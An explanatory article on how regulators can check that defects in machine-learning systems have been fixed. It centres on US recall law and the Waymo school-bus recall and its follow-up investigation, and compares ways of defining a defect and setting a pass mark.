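# How a regulator can verify that a defect in a machine-learning system has been fixed

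## What a remedy is, and why learned models make it harder to check

Much of product-safety law requires companies to correct defects in products they have already sold. A defect is a failing that the law treats as an unreasonable risk or as a breach of a rule. Whatever the company does to correct it is the remedy, or fix. Where public safety is at stake, a regulator usually judges whether the remedy was good enough.

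Regulators have long experience of checking fixes to physical parts, but far less with learned models, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that engineers wrote. Driverless cars, chatbots and many of the programs that read medical scans run on such software. When one of them fails, its maker usually changes the software and reports the problem solved. A regulator cannot easily confirm that, and the reason is clearest by comparison with a part that has no software.

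### An ordinary recall

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2018) wrote to General Motors about failures of the windshield wiper transmission, the linkage that carries the motor's motion to the wiper arms, in its Equinox and Terrain models. An engineer can write down that such a linkage must move the arms at a given rate, for a given number of cycles, in heat, frost and road salt. When linkages fail, someone takes a few apart and finds, say, a joint that corrodes because water gets past a seal. The maker designs a better seal, tests samples on a bench until they have outlasted the requirement, and ships the new part to dealers. The only work left is to fit the part and count the repaired cars.

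The count is meaningful because the new joints have been bench-tested. They are nearly alike and the loads on them are few and known, so a result from a modest sample applies to a million cars. Where a written federal standard exists, the regulator can also run the test itself. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency buys vehicles and equipment from dealers and retailers and checks them against the standards.

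Mechanical remedies can also fail, because the maker misreads the cause or recalls too few cars. The letter to General Motors opened a formal inquiry into that kind of question. But in such a case the investigator can examine the broken part and compare it with a drawing.

### What changes when the behaviour is learned

A fix to conventional software is harder to check than a fix to the wiper, but easier than a fix to a learned model. Engineers write the program's rules as source code, such as an instruction not to start the motor if the door is open. When the program misbehaves, a programmer can usually reproduce the fault, trace it to particular lines and change them, and a reviewer can compare the old and new lines. This gives less assurance than a bench test, because the written requirements for any large program have gaps, a change in one routine can upset another that relies on it,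 and nobody can run a large program through every state it might reach. But the regulator still has a cause and a change that a person can read.

With a learned model, most of that is lost too. Such a model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the formula on examples, such as camera images, compares the outputs with the desired answers, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. If *L*(*w*) is the average error with weights *w*, each step replaces *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where ∇*L*(*w*) lists how fast the error grows with each weight and η is a small step size. No one writes a rule about school buses. A software release is the numbered package that the maker sends to its products. It contains the weights, the conventional code around them,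 and often maps and settings, and it often combines several unrelated changes.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a car scores each scene as 0.6 × *R* + 0.3 × *V*, where *R* is the strength of the red light ahead and *V* is the size of the vehicle ahead, both between 0 and 1. The car stops if the score reaches 0.5. Strong sunlight washes out the red lights on a school bus, and the car drives past it. The maker retrains the system on that incident, which raises the weight on *V* from 0.3 to 0.35.

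| Scene | *R* | *V* | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus in strong sun | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48, drives on (wrong) | 0.52, stops (right) |
| School bus with dirty lamps | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.42, drives on (wrong) | 0.46, drives on (wrong) |
| Parked truck with tail lights on | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.48, drives past (right) | 0.53, stops (wrong) |

The failure that prompted the repair has gone, but the same harm can still occur with a bus whose lamps are dirty. The car also now halts behind parked trucks, even though the model has no rule about trucks that anyone could have changed. In general, if a model's output in situation *x* is *f*(*x*; *w*), a small change Δ*w* in the weights changes that output by about ∇*f*(*x*; *w*) · Δ*w*, where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. Because all situations share the weights, this change is rarely exactly zero in any of them. Most of the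 changes are too small to matter, but it is hard to find the ones that do.

Real models have far more inputs and weights than this one, so training can separate scenes that the miniature confuses. But with so many inputs, nobody can draw up the table. Its rows would have to cover every combination of road, weather, light and human behavior that the car might meet, and somebody would have to fill in "right" or "wrong" for each. Traffic law supplies some entries, such as stopping for a school bus with its red lights flashing, but no document supplies the rest. A large part of the reason engineers train a model is that they can't write out the whole rule and program it.

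Tracing the cause is no easier. Martin Haimerl of Furtwangen University made this point in a paper on medical devices that keep learning after sale, published in Christ and Quint (2020), *Artificial Intelligence Research Impact on Key Industries*. Haimerl's example is an intensive-care monitor that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. If a conventional monitor had a systematic error, its maker would fix the bug. For a learned one, Haimerl wrote, there is "no dedicated route to find the deeper reasons" and cure them, and altering the data or the model by hand can easily cause side effects.

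The same paper also shows how hard such a reason can be to find. Experienced staff often give a drug early, when they sense that a patient is about to deteriorate. The body's reaction to the drug then appears in the training data during periods that staff have labelled critical, so the monitor may learn to sound the alarm in response to the reaction instead of the illness. If it does, the alarm will fail on the ward, because staff there wait for it before giving the drug, and without the drug there is no reaction to detect. An engineer who inspected the monitor would find no faulty line of code and no single faulty weight, because the fault lies in how people behaved while the hospital was collecting its data.

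Haimerl argued from scenarios and had no record of failed repairs to cite. The contrast also somewhat overstates the reliability of repairs to conventional software, where many bug fixes fail too. Makers of learned models can try remedies such as adding data and retraining, but they have no way to get from a known cause to a change that must remove it. Each attempt is therefore closer to a guess, and only testing can show whether it worked.

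### The US recall procedure

In the United States, the same law covers windshield wipers and the software of driverless cars. Its core is sections 30118 to 30120 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, most of which Congress wrote in 1966 and 1974. The law formally gives its powers to the Secretary of Transportation, and NHTSA exercises them.

The maker normally starts the process. Under § 30118(c), it must notify NHTSA and the owners once it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith that the defect is related to motor vehicle safety". NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) explains that a defect meets that description when it involves an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury if a crash happens. NHTSA can also make the decision itself and order a recall after giving the maker a chance to argue, but makers usually file before it does.

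The maker then has five working days to send in a defect report. Part 573 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), lists what the report must contain. The maker must identify the vehicles, describe the defect and its risk, and give a chronology of the complaints, warranty claims and field reports behind its decision. If the product breaches a written standard, the maker must include test results. Section 573.6(c)(8) requires "a description of the manufacturer's program" for the remedy, but no item on the list requires evidence that the remedy works.

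The maker also doesn't need anyone's approval for its remedy. Under § 30120(a) of the U.S. Code, it may fix the defect "in any of the following ways the manufacturer chooses": repairing the vehicle, replacing it or refunding the price. It must file its programme, which the government publishes, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. Specialists at NHTSA review the report "for completeness" and ask for anything missing. In 2026, for instance, NHTSA asked Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, to describe a remedy that was still under development when Waymo recalled its software over flooded roads. *Part III Navigating NHTSA*, an industry guide by the law firm Honigman, describes the agency as typically deferring to the maker's choice of repair.

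There is a decent case for this arrangement. The maker knows the product best, and a dangerous part would stay on the road while officials reviewed the remedy. NHTSA processed 966 recalls in 2019, so approving every remedy in advance would have required a much larger agency or created a long queue.

NHTSA closely tracks how many vehicles have been repaired. Part 573 requires the maker to keep a list showing the remedy status of each vehicle by identification number. Every quarter, the maker reports how many vehicles it has repaired, how many it inspected and found sound, and how many it could not reach because of export, theft or scrapping. The 2020 text of the regulation requires these reports for six quarters, and Congress raised the number to eight in 2021. NHTSA publishes the resulting percentages. If too few owners respond, it can order further letters. It can also order the maker to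 speed up a dangerously slow remedy programme, provided that more replacement parts or repair shops would make the programme faster.

These recall procedures address a real problem, that owners ignore recall letters. When a maker can send a release to every car over the air, that problem mostly disappears, and the completion rate can reach 100% within days. That rate is accurate but nearly useless as a sign of safety. Every copy of a release is identical, so checking them one by one reveals little. The variation that matters is in the situations the cars meet, which the recall system does not count.

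The statute's one general provision on the quality of a repair, § 30120(c), requires the maker to replace the vehicle or refund its price if a repair "is not done adequately within a reasonable time". The section does not define "adequately", and replacement is an odd remedy for a software defect, because an identical car would run the same software. NHTSA nevertheless bases the recall query, its investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, on this provision. Recall queries also cover faulty notices to owners and, as Stout's *Q & A about Q's* notes, recalls that included too few vehicles. NHTSA publishes an opening document, sends the maker written requests for information and publishes its conclusions at the end. It aims to finish within eight months. If the remedy is inadequate, NHTSA can hold a hearing and issue an order.

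Recall queries are rare compared with recalls. NHTSA opened 37 new investigations of all kinds in 2019, one for every 26 recalls it processed, so it never formally re-examines most remedies. According to Honigman, recall queries usually start with complaints from owners whose repaired vehicles still show the failure. This works for a wiper, because the owner notices when it stops, but less well for a driverless car, because the people in danger may be outside the car and not know what software it runs or that anyone has repaired it.

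### Three questions in one word

When a maker calls a remedy "complete", it may be answering any of three questions:

- Is the update on every unit?
- Does the new version handle the cases that led to the recall?
- Is the hazard gone?

For the wiper, confirming that the new part was installed nearly answers the other questions, because the bench test has already shown that the part meets the requirement. In the small example above, the answers are yes, yes and no.

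Officials can blur these questions as easily as makers can. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo about cars passing stopped school buses, Topka (2025) asked about "an appropriate software fix". Waymo could have answered yes based on an installation log, a rerun of the recorded incidents, or evidence about school buses in general. Waymo later reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that all 3,067 affected vehicles had the update. But Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents behind the subsequent recall query happened after that installation.

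Rerunning the known cases is worthwhile because a release that fails them has not fixed the defect. Passing them is weaker evidence of a fix than it appears, because the maker usually had those cases while changing the model and may have trained on them directly.

The hazard is gone only if the system no longer causes the harm by any route, anywhere it operates, and the update has brought no new harm. Nobody can test every situation, so the regulator has to estimate whether this is true, and the estimate depends on how the regulator has defined the hazard. It can also depend on how people around the system behave. In an example from Christ and Quint's volume, Haimerl's monitor might raise more accurate alarms but leave patients no safer if staff come to rely on it and watch less closely.

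NHTSA had reason to doubt all three answers for Tesla's Autopilot, which holds a car's speed and steers it while the driver supervises. Tesla recalled Autopilot in December 2023 because its controls might not prevent misuse by drivers. The defect was in those controls, not in a learned model's judgement, but the remedy was software and the same difficulties apply. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) opened a recall query covering about two million vehicles, after crashes in cars that had received the remedy and after the agency's own preliminary tests of such cars. Even installation was uncertain in a sense, since owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could readily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out other updates, outside the recall, that seemed related to the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the remedy. Unlike a wiper, the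 software could change while the agency was investigating it.

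## The Waymo school bus recall and the failures that followed it

Waymo's recall over stopped school buses has an unusually full public record because one of the school districts involved had cameras on its buses and kept its own count of violations before and after the software update. In Texas, a driver who meets a school bus with its red lights flashing must stop and stay stopped while children get on or off. The bus also swings out a stop arm, a small hinged stop sign. In the school year that began in August 2025, driverless Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia.

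### The August release and the November update

A driving system of this kind detects the objects around the car, predicts what each will do in the next few seconds, and plans a path accordingly. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September.

On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a stopped school bus, on the side where children were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the children, and drove away down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and on 17 October opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013. The agency knew of only one incident, but it thought there had very likely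 been others because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo was already investigating, according to the chronology it later filed with NHTSA. It had noticed a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out, and its engineers found the behaviour responsible during October. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation", which it did not explain. The same release contained other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, so even if the passings had stopped at once, an outsider could not have told which change had stopped them.

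On 5 November, the first day of the installation, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's assurance. In one of these, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo refused the district's demand to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon.

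Those five passings are weaker evidence against the update than the district made them out to be. The videos of all 19 passings run from 19 August to 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The five therefore happened while Waymo was still installing the update, and some or all of the cars may have been running the old version. The district had reason to feel misled by the letter of 5 November, but judging the update itself requires incidents after 17 November.

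### The stated cause, and the videos that do not fit it

Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, had asked Waymo on 24 November whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced one in early December and filed it on 10 December as recall 25E084. The recall included no new software. Its remedy was the release that Waymo had finished installing on 17 November, which matters for counting the failures. The school district spoke of violations after "the November software update and December software recall", and Phil Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, wrote of two failed attempts at a fix. By Waymo's account, there was one attempt, which it reported to the government afterwards.

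Waymo explained the failure as a conflict between two parts of its software. The cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. After the August change to the prediction method, a car waiting for a school bus could determine "that it may be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle", and would then drive on to get out of the way. The software may have predicted that the bus was about to pull out, found the car in its path, and prioritized clearing the path over staying stopped. Waymo described a remedy that prioritizes staying stopped.

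If that is right, neither part might have looked faulty by itself. The courtesy feature had not caused this problem before, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average.

Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field on the recall form blank, possibly because it had already given its explanation under the description of the defect. But Waymo did not say there why the new method made a car beside a loading bus seem to be in the way, or why its tests before the August release had missed the problem. An official would want both answers before deciding whether the same fault could occur elsewhere.

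Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about thirty years, objected that the explanation "simply does not match up with the videos". In many of them, the car never visibly slows or stops. In at least one, it stops only when it is almost past the bus. Cars that stop and start again generally don't appear to be making way for the bus. Koopman added that a bus with its door open isn't about to move, so the car doesn't need to get out of its way.

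Others who saw the evidence described it similarly. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported that some cars do not stop in videos obtained by KXAN, a local television station. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, the Austin district's transport director, said that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign and that some approached without stopping at all.

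Koopman was working from video, which shows what a car did but not what its software computed. Waymo's account also covers slightly more than cars that stopped and then drove on. It includes cars that were "stopping", and the first event in its chronology is a car that slowed to 5 mph and then continued. A car that passes a bus without slowing is still hard to reconcile with that account. The most likely explanation is that there were at least two faults and Waymo described one of them.

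The dates are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Waymo wrote that the behaviour appeared only with the release of 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September. The district's videos start on 19 August. If that date is right, something else was making cars pass buses before the defect described in the recall existed.

NHTSA had meanwhile defined the problem more broadly. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked about every case, whatever the reason, of a Waymo car passing a school bus that was preparing to load, loading or finishing, or that had its stop arm out. It asked how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, what part remote staff played, and what had caused each incident. It also wanted video from 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after, with a rendering of the car's planned path and the movements it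 predicted for other road users. Those renderings could largely settle Koopman's objection, because an investigator could see from them whether the software had expected the bus to move in each incident.

### Seven buses in a car park

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the use of the district's buses and a car park. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. For four hours, district staff did whatever Waymo's people asked. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News, "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations."

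Hafezizadeh described the session as a test of the software. Waymo, in a statement in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, described it as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Waymo's description seems more accurate, as neither side has mentioned a score or a result that would have counted as failing. The later violations don't show that the session was useless, because Waymo was still reviewing the data in January and the cars on the road may not yet have benefited from it.

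The only fault in the recall is that the car recognises a bus's signals but drives on out of misplaced courtesy. Data on light patterns would do little to fix that, though it would help a car that fails to recognise the signals. Waymo therefore appears to have been working on a second problem within weeks of reporting the first one solved.

On 19 December, a month after the update had reached every car, a bus camera in Austin recorded a Waymo moving through an opposing lane while a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus (Education Week, 2026). By the middle of January, the district had counted 24 incidents in total.

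### The incident of 12 January 2026

One of the 24 is known in much more detail than the rest. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate vehicles, is examining the Austin incidents. On 3 March 2026 it published a preliminary account of this one, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, and it has warned that details may change.

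At about 7:55 a.m., in clear, dry daylight, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped to pick up students. The street has two lanes each way, a turning lane, and no barrier down the middle. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then overtook the bus.

The stationary Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth passenger vehicle went by. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed it, but nobody crashed.

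On these facts, the remedy in recall 25E084 may have worked as Waymo described it. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car moved to get out of the bus's way. It stopped, as the law requires, and left only after a person gave it a wrong answer. The children at the kerb faced the same danger as before, but from a different cause. If Waymo had replayed every earlier incident through the new software and the car had stayed stopped each time, the result would have been correct but would not have covered this failure.

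Waymo's remedy was a change to the software in the car, but NHTSA's December letter had defined the system to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the driving. That definition covers both the worker in Michigan and the wording of the question the software sent. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker answered as they did, what they could see, or why the software needed to ask about a bus with strobing lights in daylight. Two days after this incident, the district recorded another, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and the NTSB is examining that too.

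### The recall query and the conflicting counts

In a Bloomberg interview in February 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, would not confirm outright that the problem was solved, according to School Transportation News' *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened recall query RQ26006 in its place. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns, according to figures in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the incidents that followed it.

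NHTSA opened this recall query because "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the agency's opening document, reports that NHTSA lists eight traffic citations from the Austin district and marks the total as confidential. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, gives 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta. The Independent cited a different figure, KXAN's count of 22 Austin videos, seven of which show children.

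| Source of the count | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, in the recall report | 12 | Citations that Waymo tied to the stated defect, 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| Austin ISD, November letter | 19 | Passings recorded in Austin, 19 August to 14 November 2025 |
| KXAN, in The Independent | 22 | Austin videos, school year to mid-January 2026 |
| Austin district, in School Transportation News | 24 | Passings in Austin, school year to mid-January 2026 |
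| Atlanta schools, in Claims Journal | 6 | Violations recorded by the public schools there |
| NHTSA, in Bot Mutiny | 8, total withheld | Austin citations listed in the query's opening document |

Most of the differences come from the dates and from what each party counted. The 19 and the 24 are the same tally taken two months apart, and Reuters was still using the older figure a year later. Waymo's 12 ends on the same day as the district's 19 but leaves out at least seven Austin passings. Some of these may have happened before 25 September, and Waymo may not have received every citation by the time it filed. It may also have judged that some had a different cause, in which case the recall never covered them. The public record doesn't explain why NHTSA lists only eight.

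NHTSA's "majority" is harder to reconcile with the district's figures. Nineteen of the 24 Austin passings happened before the update was complete, and five after. If most of NHTSA's incidents came after the update, the agency must either have left out many of the 19 or know of many later incidents missing from the district's January total. Those incidents could have happened in other cities or later in 2026, or Waymo's own monitoring could have detected them, as it did the 5 mph event, without a citation.

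The majority is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two periods differ so much in length. About nine weeks passed between the wide deployment of the August release and the end of the November installation. Almost a year then passed before the query opened, with schools in session for roughly 35 weeks of it. If the remedy had halved the number of incidents from two a week to one, there would still have been more after it (35) than before it (18). The majority does establish that the incidents did not stop on the day Waymo gave as the end of the defect.

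### Waymo's replies

One of Waymo's defences, made in the recall filing, is that the behaviour had caused no collisions. This appears to be true of the school bus incidents generally. A Waymo car did strike a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but NHTSA opened a separate investigation into that. The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the repair worked, however, because there had been none before it either.

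The company also claimed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at these encounters, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It also cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, but that figure covers driving in general, not encounters with school buses. Doing better than human drivers is a low standard, since Austin's cameras catch them illegally passing school buses about 7,000 times a year. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's.

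Koopman, who judges robotaxis against careful human drivers rather than average ones, made a rough comparison with human drivers in Austin. Waymo had 24 violations among about 200 cars there, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with roughly 1 per 100 for the city's human drivers. This overstates the gap, because robotaxis spend much more of the day on the road than private cars and so encounter more buses. Neither side has published the rate that would settle the comparison, which is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for its number of encounters.

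In its latest and best reply, Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. No outside body has confirmed this, and some incidents may go uncited because a citation depends on a camera, a reviewer and a police department. Still, schools were open for around 20 weeks in that time. At the previous autumn's rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have had about 30. If the cameras were working and the district was still sending out tickets, Waymo's record around school buses had improved a great deal.

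But the cars' performance around school buses had improved by March 2026, four months after the update that Waymo reported as the remedy. Waymo has kept changing its software since that update, so a later change may be what now keeps its cars from passing stopped school buses. NHTSA could therefore find both that the remedy was inadequate and that the cars have since become safe. If it meets its usual target of eight months, it will reach a conclusion in about July 2027, and Waymo will probably have replaced the software again by then.

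## Defining the defect and the pass mark

Whether Waymo fixed its school bus defect depends partly on how the defect is defined. A regulator can define a learned model's failure by its outcome (the car passes a stopped school bus), its cause (the car drives on to clear the way for a priority vehicle) or the condition in which it appears (the car passes stopped buses in low sun, or on roads with a central turning lane). All three definitions may fit the incidents that led to a recall but differ on which later incidents count as the same defect. The regulator also needs a pass mark, a stated and testable condition under which the remedy counts as complete, and there are at least five candidates.

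### One set of incidents under three definitions

Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses and passes 20 of them. Investigators trace 12 of the passings to the car's tendency to clear the way, and find that 6 of the 20 happened in low sun. The maker sends out an update. The fleet then meets another 10,000 stopped buses and passes five. The example is invented, though one of the passings involves a remote worker and resembles a real one from January 2026.

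| Passing after the update | Outcome: passes a stopped bus | Cause: drives on to clear the way | Condition: passes a bus in low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun hides the red lights from the cameras | Yes | No | Yes |
| In low sun, the car takes the red lights for a parked van's | Yes | No | Yes |
| Under cloud, a remote worker gives the car a wrong answer | Yes | No | No |
| At dusk, a truck hides the bus until the car is beside it | Yes | No | No |
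| At midday, the car treats a painted turning lane as a barrier between the two directions | Yes | No | No |
| Total before and after | 20, then 5 | 12, then 0 | 6, then 2 |

If the defect is defined by its cause, the maker has fixed it. If it is defined by its outcome, the maker has cut the passings by three quarters but has not ended them. If it is defined by the condition in which it occurs, the answer depends on how many buses the fleet met in low sun before and after the update. If it met 600 before and only 100 afterwards, because the season had changed, its failure rate in low sun rose from 1% to 2%. Two passings are too few to establish that the cars got worse, but they are not evidence of a repair either.

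Defining a defect by its cause favors the maker, because the maker writes the explanation and holds the logs that could contradict it. If a car later passes a school bus for a different reason, that is a new matter and the old recall stays closed. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA is even narrower because it also defines the recalled product by software version. It covers releases from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the 5 November release, so a car with newer software falls outside the recall however it behaves around school buses.

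The public also has an interest in the cause, because engineers can do little about "passes buses" until they know why it happens, and the same cause can produce harms well beyond the one that exposed it. A car that wrongly clears the way for a school bus may do the same beside a fire engine, and a definition limited to school buses would miss that.

Checking the cause is the difficult part. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) explains why outcomes alone cannot identify it. Let *o* stand for everything on record and *z* for the hidden cause. An explanation amounts to a rule *q*(*z* | *o*), which gives the probability of each cause for a given record. Multiplying this by the probability of the record gives the model *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*), and summing over *z* returns *p*(*o*) whatever the rule. Rival explanations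 therefore fit the record equally well, and more records of the same kind will not show which is correct.

Mukundan and colleagues were concerned with decisions about people, such as hiring, but their argument also applies to street video. A car that stops for a bus and then moves off may have predicted that the bus was about to leave, or it may have stopped detecting the lights. Even a hundred such videos would not show which happened. A regulator would need the car's own records, of the kind NHTSA requested from Waymo. If it accepts a definition of the defect by cause without seeing those records, it is relying on the maker's word for both the cause and its removal.

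A definition by outcome suits the regulator and the people at risk. Footage from a camera on the bus is enough to apply it, and the maker cannot exclude an incident by offering a new explanation. The definition is harder on the maker, which has to answer for a remote worker's mistake as well as for its software and can never be sure the matter is closed. The maker may also prevent the outcome with a crude fix, such as making its cars brake for every large yellow vehicle.

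Conditions are most useful to people who must decide now where the cars may drive. A city can keep the cars off certain streets at 7:30 in the morning without understanding the model's weights, and a test track can often reproduce a condition when it cannot reproduce a cause. But a condition is only a pattern that somebody noticed. Koopman expects that the same failures happen in places where school buses have no cameras to record them. "In Austin" would look like a condition of the failure if the recorded incidents were the only evidence.

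On balance, the maker should use the defect's cause to find a repair, and the regulator should judge the repair by its outcome. This does not settle how many passings are too many.

### Five pass marks

Suppose that in the city where the system passed five stopped buses in 10,000 encounters, average drivers pass 20 in 10,000 and careful drivers pass about one.

| Pass mark | What the regulator must measure | Result here |
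|---|---|---|
| No recurrence | Every passing since the update, including those that no camera caught | Fail |
| A rate below a stated number, say 15 in 10,000 | Passings and encounters | Pass |
| Better than human drivers on average | Passings and encounters, for the cars and for human drivers in the same places | Pass |
| As safe as a careful driver in each situation | What the car did in each kind of situation, and what a careful driver would have done | Fail |
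| No unreasonable risk | How often a passing would injure someone, how badly, and what prevention would cost | A matter of judgement |

**No recurrence** is easy to understand and matches the law on stopped school buses, which permits no violations. But the test becomes harder to pass as the fleet grows. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a fleet that meets 1,000 buses has about a 90% chance of a clean record (*e*^−0.1). A fleet of identical cars that meets 50,000 buses has less than a 1% chance (*e*^−5). The test also gives a maker a reason not to look for failures, since undetected ones do not count.

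**A stated failure rate** avoids penalizing larger fleets because it divides failures by encounters. The maker knows in advance what it has to achieve, and an outsider can repeat the calculation. How much evidence the calculation needs is a separate question of sample size. The main objection is that an official has to choose the rate and defend it, which means saying publicly that some cars will pass some buses. A rate can also hide a concentrated danger, because a fleet could meet it even if all five passings happened at one awkward stop where the car fails every time.

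A pass mark of **better than human drivers on average** rests on an argument about total harm. If robotaxis illegally pass school buses less often than the drivers they replace, keeping them off the road until they are perfect means more illegal passings in the meantime. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided, on 2 December 2025, to conduct a recall.

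The argument weakens as the average covers more kinds of situations. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers injure 100 people in ordinary traffic and one beside a school bus, while robotaxis injure 50 and five. The robotaxis are nearly twice as safe overall, with 55 injuries against 101, even though they are five times as dangerous to children getting off a bus. Koopman adds that human drivers learn from being caught. An assistant chief of the school district's police said that, in the autumn term, about 98% of drivers ticketed for passing a bus in Austin did not get a second ticket. That comparison favors humans, because an ordinary driver meets few school buses and may avoid a second ticket by luck.

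Koopman's own standard is that a robotaxi must do no worse than "a careful and competent human driver" in every situation. Koopman says that this does not demand perfection, and that a robotaxi that can't meet the standard in some clear-cut situation should stay out of that situation until it can. The best argument for the standard is that it stops a maker from offsetting danger to one group with safety for another. It also lets a regulator act on very little data, because a regulator doesn't need statistics to decide that a careful driver who can see a school bus's flashing red lights and extended stop arm would stay stopped.

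This standard depends heavily on how the regulator defines a "situation". Broad categories turn the standard back into an average, but if the categories are narrow enough, every system will fail in some of them, and so would a careful human. Someone also has to define the careful driver. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, does this for a few motorway manoeuvres with a model driver that has a set reaction delay and braking strength. No one has an equivalent model for everything that can happen beside a school bus, so the regulator would need expert judges for much of it.

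**Unreasonable risk** is the test US vehicle safety law already applies to defects. It covers both how bad a failure is and how often it happens, and officials can apply it to a hazard that nobody foresaw. In 1975 a federal appeals court, ruling on cracked General Motors truck wheels, held that a defect means a significant number of failures, and that "significant" depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and how much the part matters to safety.

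That flexibility also lets each side reach the answer it prefers. Waymo's recall report cites the lack of collisions and the fact that the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working fully while the cars drove past the buses. On that view, passing a bus is a low-risk traffic offence. The school district could reply that even a car with good sensors has little room to avoid a child who steps out from behind a bus. To choose between these views, the regulator needs to know the probability that a passing injures someone, and a record with no injuries gives little information about that.

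For school buses, the most defensible choice is probably to combine a stated rate per encounter with Koopman's standard for a short published list of clear-cut situations. The rate would catch frequent failures of any kind, and the list would prevent a system from passing on a good average despite the worst failures.

### Meta's housing advertisements

The US government has written a numeric pass mark for a learned system into a court order at least once. On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, over how it chose who saw housing advertisements. The complaint alleged that Meta had deliberately classified users by characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and sex, and that its algorithms affected protected groups differently. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the suit as the government's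 first case against algorithmic bias under that law.

The suit challenged three of Meta's practices. Meta let advertisers include or exclude people by protected traits, offered a machine-learning tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and used machine-learning models to pick which members of the chosen audience would see the ad. The pass mark concerns the last practice, which can skew who sees an ad even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

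Meta settled at once, while denying liability. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, the civil penalty was $115,054, the most the Act then allowed. Meta also gave up the audience-finding tool for housing ads and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, intended to make the group of people who see a housing ad more similar to the group eligible to see it.

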